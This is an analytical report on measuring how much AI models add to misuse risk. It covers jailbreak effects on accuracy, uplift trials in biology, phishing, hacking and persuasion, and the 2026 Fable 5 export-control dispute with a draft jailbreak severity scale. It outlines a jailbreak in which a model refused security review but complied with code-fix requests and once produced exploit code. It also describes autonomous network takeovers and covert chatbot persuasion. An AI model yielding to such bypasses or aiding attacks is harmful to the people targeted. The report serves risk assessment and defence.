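Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger versions of Llama 3.1 about as much as that of smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and suggests that stronger models lose less. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on harmless biology and other science questions. They work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how safe its models appear, but this result is unfavourable to the company. The table gives average accuracy for the weakest model and for the strongest, which they set to its maximum reasoning effort.

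| Accuracy (%) | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

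Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions, and it lost about 3.5% on average on the other four tests. For estimating harm, the remaining accuracy matters more than the share lost. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, scored without a jailbreak.

This result may differ from the earlier finding because the attacks were different. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text of a question, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recovering the original. Some of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested have another model rewrite the question. If the rewriting loses a necessary detail, a stronger model can't recover it.

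An average over 28 jailbreaks also includes many that would not help an attacker, since most do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% and got past the deployed classifiers on most test requests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse.

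Jailbreaks may affect performance differently on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Zhu and colleagues adapted the attacks from ones designed for single questions, and they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could preserve more of the model's ability.

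### From harmless questions to harmful tasks

Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy about as much on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Their tests probably overstate how accurate a novice's answers would be, because they relied on answer options and an answer key, which someone attempting an unfamiliar procedure wouldn't have. The questions were multiple-choice, and for each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the one that scored best against the key.

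For other crimes, a test with exact answers may exaggerate the loss of ability. One wrong step spoils a maths solution, but a fraudulent email can contain several clumsy sentences and still deceive its reader. Nikolić and colleagues mention an earlier study, AgentHarm, which tested jailbroken models on multi-step tasks and graded some on questions such as whether a phishing email was convincing. The study found little loss of ability, but it used only one jailbreak.

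The size of the discount therefore depends on the model, the attack and the task. For a strong current model and an attack that defeats its safeguards, the 2026 results support little or no discount on short factual questions, but the evidence on long projects is too limited to estimate one. Even a fully accurate answer helps only someone who can act on it, and researchers need trials with human participants to measure whether people can.

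## Measuring what AI adds to a search engine

An uplift trial estimates *p₁ − p₀*, the improvement in a person's chance of success. Researchers set a task, give some participants a model, limit the others to the internet, and compare the results. If researchers assign the model at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

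Such trials are slow and expensive compared with jailbreak tests. METR (2026), a research organization that helped run the largest laboratory trial so far, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Four leading models came out while it was running.

### Choices that shape the result

What a trial can show depends on its comparison group. Most researchers let this group use search engines, reference works and videos but not AI tools. Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document on a model's tests that a company publishes at release), likewise measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. In a trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using only Beam or only an existing model, Kimi K3. This design measures what releasing Beam would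 add for someone who already has Kimi K3, which could be close to zero even if both models were far more useful than a search engine. People who disagree about how serious a single jailbreak is often do so because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

The measured uplift also depends on which version of the model participants use. A trial with a helpful-only model estimates *p₁* for someone who has already got past the safeguards, so a risk modeller still has to multiply the uplift by *q*. If participants use the public version, refusals have already reduced the measured uplift, and multiplying by *q* would count the safeguards twice.

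Researchers also choose whether to test novices or experts, and whether participants write a plan or do physical work. A plan takes hours to produce and experts can grade it, whereas laboratory work takes weeks. Some trials teach participants to use the model beforehand or pair them with someone who already knows how. Results from untrained people may be a poor guide to what an attacker could do after months of learning to use a model well.

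### Trials of written plans

RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI published the best-known early trials in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the average accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

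Anthropic ran small trials in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude without safeguards. The uplift Anthropic found contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

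Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In every domain except nuclear, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant science but not completed a degree in it. Some participants planned from scratch with the model, some planned without it, and some planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists scored the plans step by step without knowing who had used the model. This design let the researchers estimate separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so part of any improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time.

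Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but when Gupta and colleagues compared them with plans from people who had a search engine, they confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain. A grader who saw only the assisted plans might have concluded that the model was dangerous in other domains too.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that METR helped to run. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions during eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that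 included irrelevant ones.

The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All participants first took a four-hour course in using such models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

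The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Very few people in either group managed it, and far fewer than anyone had expected:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

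The group with models did slightly worse, succeeding 0.79 times as often as the other group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

A result of this kind is not evidence that the uplift is zero. After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated how often a study of this size would detect a real effect, given how few of the internet group succeeded. If models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If models tripled the odds, it would still have missed the effect 27% of the time.

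Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that access gives some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test specified beforehand.

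The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend that falls short of significance.

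Estimating harm requires converting the ratio into a difference in probability. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded with the internet alone, this implies a gain of about 2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9. These figures describe success at the trial's tasks, not the chance of making a weapon. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. But it also barred them from asking other people for help or studying between sessions, which a real attacker could do.

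Forecasters do not assume that harm rises in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains on tasks done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices attempted questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either with models or without them throughout.

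Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that novices without them had (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The headline result is worded as "4.16 times as accurate", and reviews such as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeat that wording, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The choice of measure can also make similar results look different. In the cell-growing task, success rates of 68.8% and 55.3% give a ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8.

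On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The uplift disappeared on one long virology problem, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which that problem was based, and they suggest that participants therefore had to read the right source rather than search for it. A problem with the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that task, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that some of the uplift in other tasks comes from finding information quickly. That would matter less to an attacker who already has the right document.

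The models had ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of participants with access to a model gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Many of the questions were academic, and a model might have no reason to refuse them, so this result is weak evidence of how the same safeguards would handle an explicit request for a weapon.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

Both studies used models from roughly the same months of 2025, so better models can't explain why the computer tasks showed so much more uplift. Scoring explains part of the difference. A written answer can earn credit for each correct part, but a laboratory procedure usually fails if any essential step fails. Help that improves most steps can therefore raise a written score considerably while barely changing how often people complete the procedure, which is close to what Hong and colleagues saw.

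Some of the necessary skills are also hard to describe in words. Participants had to keep samples free of contamination and judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

Novices also have trouble recognizing bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, which an expert might have noticed. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

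Some participants used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so lack of use is unlikely to be the whole explanation. METR warns that trials may underestimate what models could do for people with months to learn or with better tools built around the models. The laboratory result also comes from models that their developers have since replaced several times.

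The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more worrying results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarizes AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. The gain was in writing procedures, not in carrying them out. AISI also says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but this establishes uplift only if fewer people succeed without one. AISI's statement is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which four novices completed the core tasks with models and five did so without them.

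### Experts

Experts are far fewer than novices but start much closer to success, so a small amount of help could matter more for them. Anthropic distinguishes between the danger that a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make known weapons and the danger that it substitutes for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic already applies protections against the first danger to its strongest models because it can't rule out that they have this ability. Its trials increasingly focus on the second.

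In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used a helpful-only version of the model and six used the internet alone. Summaries of the trial report average scores of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though one lists 0.27 for the internet-only group. Anthropic calls the improvement significant.

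The scoring sheet also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure did not work. Procedures written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of them on average, and the best contained two. Every procedure would therefore have failed if followed as written, despite the large gain in average score. A skilled biologist might notice and correct some of the mistakes while working, so the counts do not show that *p₁* is zero. Biologists using two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 and 6.6 critical failures. The group using the newer Opus 4.6 may have done worse because the groups were small, with ten people each, or because it had a shorter period in which to complete its 16 hours.

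Anthropic has since tested two stronger models. In June 2026, it compared seven chemists who used Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported a significant uplift. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the result considerably. Five teams also used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

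Anthropic considers another exercise its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace scarce experts. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

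When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly stronger model released in September 2026, the two specialist teams finished marginally ahead of the three generalist ones, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Together, the exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but with so few teams neither ranking means much. Every team had the model, so the exercises do not measure uplift over the internet, and the 72.5 days is an estimate by graders rather than the result of a team working without AI.

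In the second exercise, seven of the nine participants who were asked said the task would have been impossible without the model. Such impressions need checking against measured results. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs had helped.

Expertise may also increase what people get from a model. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's answers tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into later steps. Specialists had an advantage because they noticed a conflict between parts of a design, which was missing from the model's output. If this pattern holds in the laboratory, a trial of novices would understate the uplift for trained people. METR expects a trial of experts to be harder to run, because they are harder to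 recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

### Phishing and hacking

Email fraud is easier to test under realistic conditions, because researchers can send messages and count the clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into following a link, to 101 participants. Of those who received a generic email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI tools researched and wrote without help, and 56% where a person also checked the AI's work.

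The uplift is 42 percentage points if the fraudster would otherwise have sent the generic email, and zero if they would have sent the expert's. A skilled fraudster would gain mainly in speed and cost, which affect the number of attempts in the four-factor product, not the chance that each one succeeds. A click is also only an early step, and some people who click will never hand over money or a password.

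For hacking, there is less controlled evidence on people working with a model, and it is older. In *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 volunteers at Meta attempted simulated attacks, first with only the internet and then, on a different problem of similar difficulty, with the company's Llama 3 405B model as well. About half had experience in attacking computer systems. Neither they nor the novices made significantly more progress with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have inflated its apparent benefit, or a harder second problem could have hidden it. Participants were not randomly assigned to use the model, so the experiment can't separate these effects from the model's own. Current models are also much stronger than any available in 2024, so neither study puts an upper limit on the uplift today.

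### Models acting alone

Researchers can test a model much faster without human participants, by giving it a goal and tools and recording how far it gets. In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, on two OpenAI models that attacked a simulated company network. The network was well protected, and its designers had not planted any weaknesses. Both models took control of it in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

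AISI had turned the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test demonstrated a capability, but it had no comparison group, so a risk modeller has to get *p₀* from another source. For a novice facing a well-protected network, *p₀* is presumably close to zero, so almost all of the model's success would count as uplift. For a professional team that could have broken in anyway, the model might mostly save time and money.

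People using a model can do worse than the model does alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3%. The novices overrode good answers, asked poor questions or chose badly between models that disagreed. In the Mythos Preview trial, by contrast, five runs by the model alone produced procedures with an average of 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 for biologists who used it.

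For computer crime, these tests come fairly close to measuring the harmful act itself, because an agent that can break into a test network could try the same on a real one. In biology, someone still has to do the physical work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every model they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot running a model's instructions assembled the intended DNA. Such automation could reduce the need for manual skill, but only for people with access to the equipment.

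A high score on an automated biology test may also be weak evidence that a design would work. Anthropic plans to drop one such test because its scoring could reject valid designs and pass ones with no biological function.

### Persuasion

In tests of persuasion, the natural baseline is a human persuader. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), AI systems changed more minds than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These comparisons apply directly to someone who could hire skilled people instead, and the uplift would be larger for someone who couldn't.

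How a model tries to persuade people also has a very large effect on how much their opinions change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

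If we used the figure for open persuasion to estimate harm from a covert influence campaign, the estimate would therefore be about twenty times too high, even before accounting for how many people the campaign reached. The covert figure depends on how often people happened to raise the subject, so it may not apply to a campaign that steers conversations towards its message. Harm from fraud is even harder to estimate from these results. The donation experiment measured real payments, but a persuasion rate from an open appeal for money can't be used to estimate how often fraud would succeed, because a fraudster has to keep up a lie with someone who may become suspicious.

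## Rating one jailbreak's severity, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

An uplift trial can take more than a year, but when someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer, and sometimes a government, may have only days to decide how much harm it could do. In June 2026, a disagreement over one such report took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about two and a half weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work.

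On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the order, which covered every destination and any "foreign person", including people already in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

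### The government's concern and the Amazon finding

Lutnick's letter gave a legal ground for the restrictions. According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. News Times reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order.

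Press reports give more of the reasoning. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. An article on the University of Georgia's site describes a belief that someone who disabled Fable 5's safeguards would have full access to Mythos 5's capabilities.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security specialist, to review their report. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that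 tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts of the negotiations conflict. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The Executive Brief also cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the Amazon technique. Such use would be evidence of an actual attempt, which no laboratory test can provide, but the basis for the suspicion is unclear.

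### What other models could do

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its first statement described a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

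In terms of the earlier formula, the researchers had shown that *q*, the chance of getting past the safeguards, was high for one kind of request. Anthropic answered that *p₁ − p₀*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, was close to zero.

Moussouris largely agreed. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the research report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Her opinion comes from outside Anthropic, although Anthropic chose her to give it. More than 120 security and technology professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

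The government's view had some outside support. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), wrote that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. It also called a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the code flaws in the Amazon test, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak technique. Much less capable models could find those flaws, so the test was too easy to reveal any advantage Fable 5 might have. The same request applied to code with subtle, undiscovered flaws might have drawn on abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. A better test would apply the technique to hard problems that Mythos 5 can solve and other public models can't, then count how many Fable 5 solves.

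The government's inference was also weak if it rested only on the Amazon report. A technique that gets a model to repair ordinary code does not necessarily get it to break into a protected network. Anthropic says that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's cost tests in July found none either. That is limited reassurance, because the same tests found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak has gotten that model to help with cyberattacks.

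Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The new classifier therefore probably prevents very little harm of the kind the Amazon researchers demonstrated. The classifier would matter much more if the technique could also give access to abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

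Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), which referred to the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say in the quoted passage how much of the change came from the new classifier and how much from a reassessment of the original finding.

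*White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) cites Wired's reporting that officials had wanted Fable 5 to be impossible to jailbreak. Under that standard, any jailbreak would be enough to keep a model off the market, whatever its severity. No developer could meet that standard. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers and governments therefore need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

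### The draft severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
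|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

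Capability gain is about how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter could use might still give that person hacking abilities far beyond their own. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to identify those two, so the capability gain score is lower.

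The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Two rules modify the arithmetic. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, which the scorer may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

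- The jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- An attacker could combine the jailbreak with another unresolved one to do much more damage.

The rule about zero gain agrees with the formula for added harm, but the scale and the formula differ when the gain is just above zero. The formula multiplies its factors, so a very small gain keeps the result small unless the number of attempts is very large. The scale adds its factors, so a jailbreak that offers slight help could be given a higher level than its gain justifies because it is public, broad and easy to use. The scale also leaves out how many people want to attack and how much their victims would lose.

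The dispute over Fable 5 is almost entirely about the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing beyond existing tools, its capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. If the technique could unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, as officials feared, it would score near the top for capability gain. Its other scores would then also count, and Moussouris's finding that the bypass was easy would raise the severity rating.

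### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is rated severe. In a third case, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

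The model does the same thing in all three cases and only the baseline changes, so a severity rating needs a date and may need revising. The jailbreak works equally well in each case, so its success rate would not reflect the change.

The Log4Shell example favours the principle because public knowledge of the flaw helped defenders as well as attackers. Software makers could repair it, and companies could scan for it. A baseline can also rise because a competitor releases a model that is better at finding unknown flaws. Defenders can use that model too, but nobody has yet repaired the flaws it will find.

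### When developers cite one another's models

Comparing a jailbroken model with existing tools is the right way to estimate how much harm that one model adds. But if every developer makes this comparison, the results can leave out harm that the models cause together.

In the invented fraud from earlier, 1% of attempts succeed without AI and victims lose $5 million a year. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, any of which raises the chance of success to 5%, and losses rise to $25 million a year. Withdrawing one model would not reduce losses, because fraudsters could use either of the others. Each company could truthfully report that its model added nothing to the losses, although AI as a whole had added $20 million a year.

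The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose four companies release models in turn, and each model raises the chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, adding $5 million in expected losses. A government that stepped in only when a model added more than $10 million would never act, even though expected losses would have risen by the same $20 million.

The baseline also affects what Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. Anthropic aims to block it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It treats finding a flaw as low-risk if those models can find it too. As competitors' models improve, more requests count as low-risk. If every developer followed this policy, each developer's new release would give the others a reason to allow more requests.

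Anthropic defends the policy by arguing that when attackers can already find a flaw with another model, blocking Fable 5 mainly stops defenders from finding and repairing it. Luta Security argues similarly, citing the 1990s export controls that left web browsers with weak encryption. The argument is strongest where defenders can repair flaws quickly, and weaker for old equipment and neglected software, where attackers may be able to use a known flaw for years.

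The severity rating also depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. In its first statement on Fable 5, Anthropic compared the model with others that found the flaws without a jailbreak. Its draft scale refers more broadly to tools and information that attackers can already access. That could include a competitor's model with weak safeguards, such as the two that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists as costing under $300 each to jailbreak. If such models count, the least protected one sets the baseline for the whole industry, and a jailbreak of a better-protected model with similar abilities could score zero.

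A developer could avoid much of the problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the tools available now and one with the tools available on a fixed date. Anthropic's biology trials already use a fixed date. The comparison with current tools helps in deciding whether to withdraw a particular model. The fixed-date comparison shows how far AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do, and would help a government decide whether to set rules for all developers.

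### Who does the scoring

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low ratings. Under the draft, the score for capability gain matters most, because a zero ends the process. A company could reach zero without breaking any rule by choosing a generous list of comparison tools. The ban on lowering the final level does not prevent this, because it applies only after the scores have been added up.

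Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers already have reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. The two also describe companies that grade reports against unpublished criteria and dispute researchers' assessments. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has experience of the process but also stands to benefit from more outside testing.

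They support the draft scale and want other developers to help extend it beyond computer crime. They also propose that an independent expert hear appeals against a company's grading, and that an outside organization eventually receive and grade all reports. Anthropic has opened a reporting program for computer-security jailbreaks of Fable 5 that does not require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. The program pays nothing, and Anthropic still reviews the submissions itself.

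Moving the decision to a government would not guarantee a better rating. In June, Commerce made its decision without publishing a technical assessment, so outside experts could not check its reasoning. Anthropic at least named the models it had compared with Fable 5.

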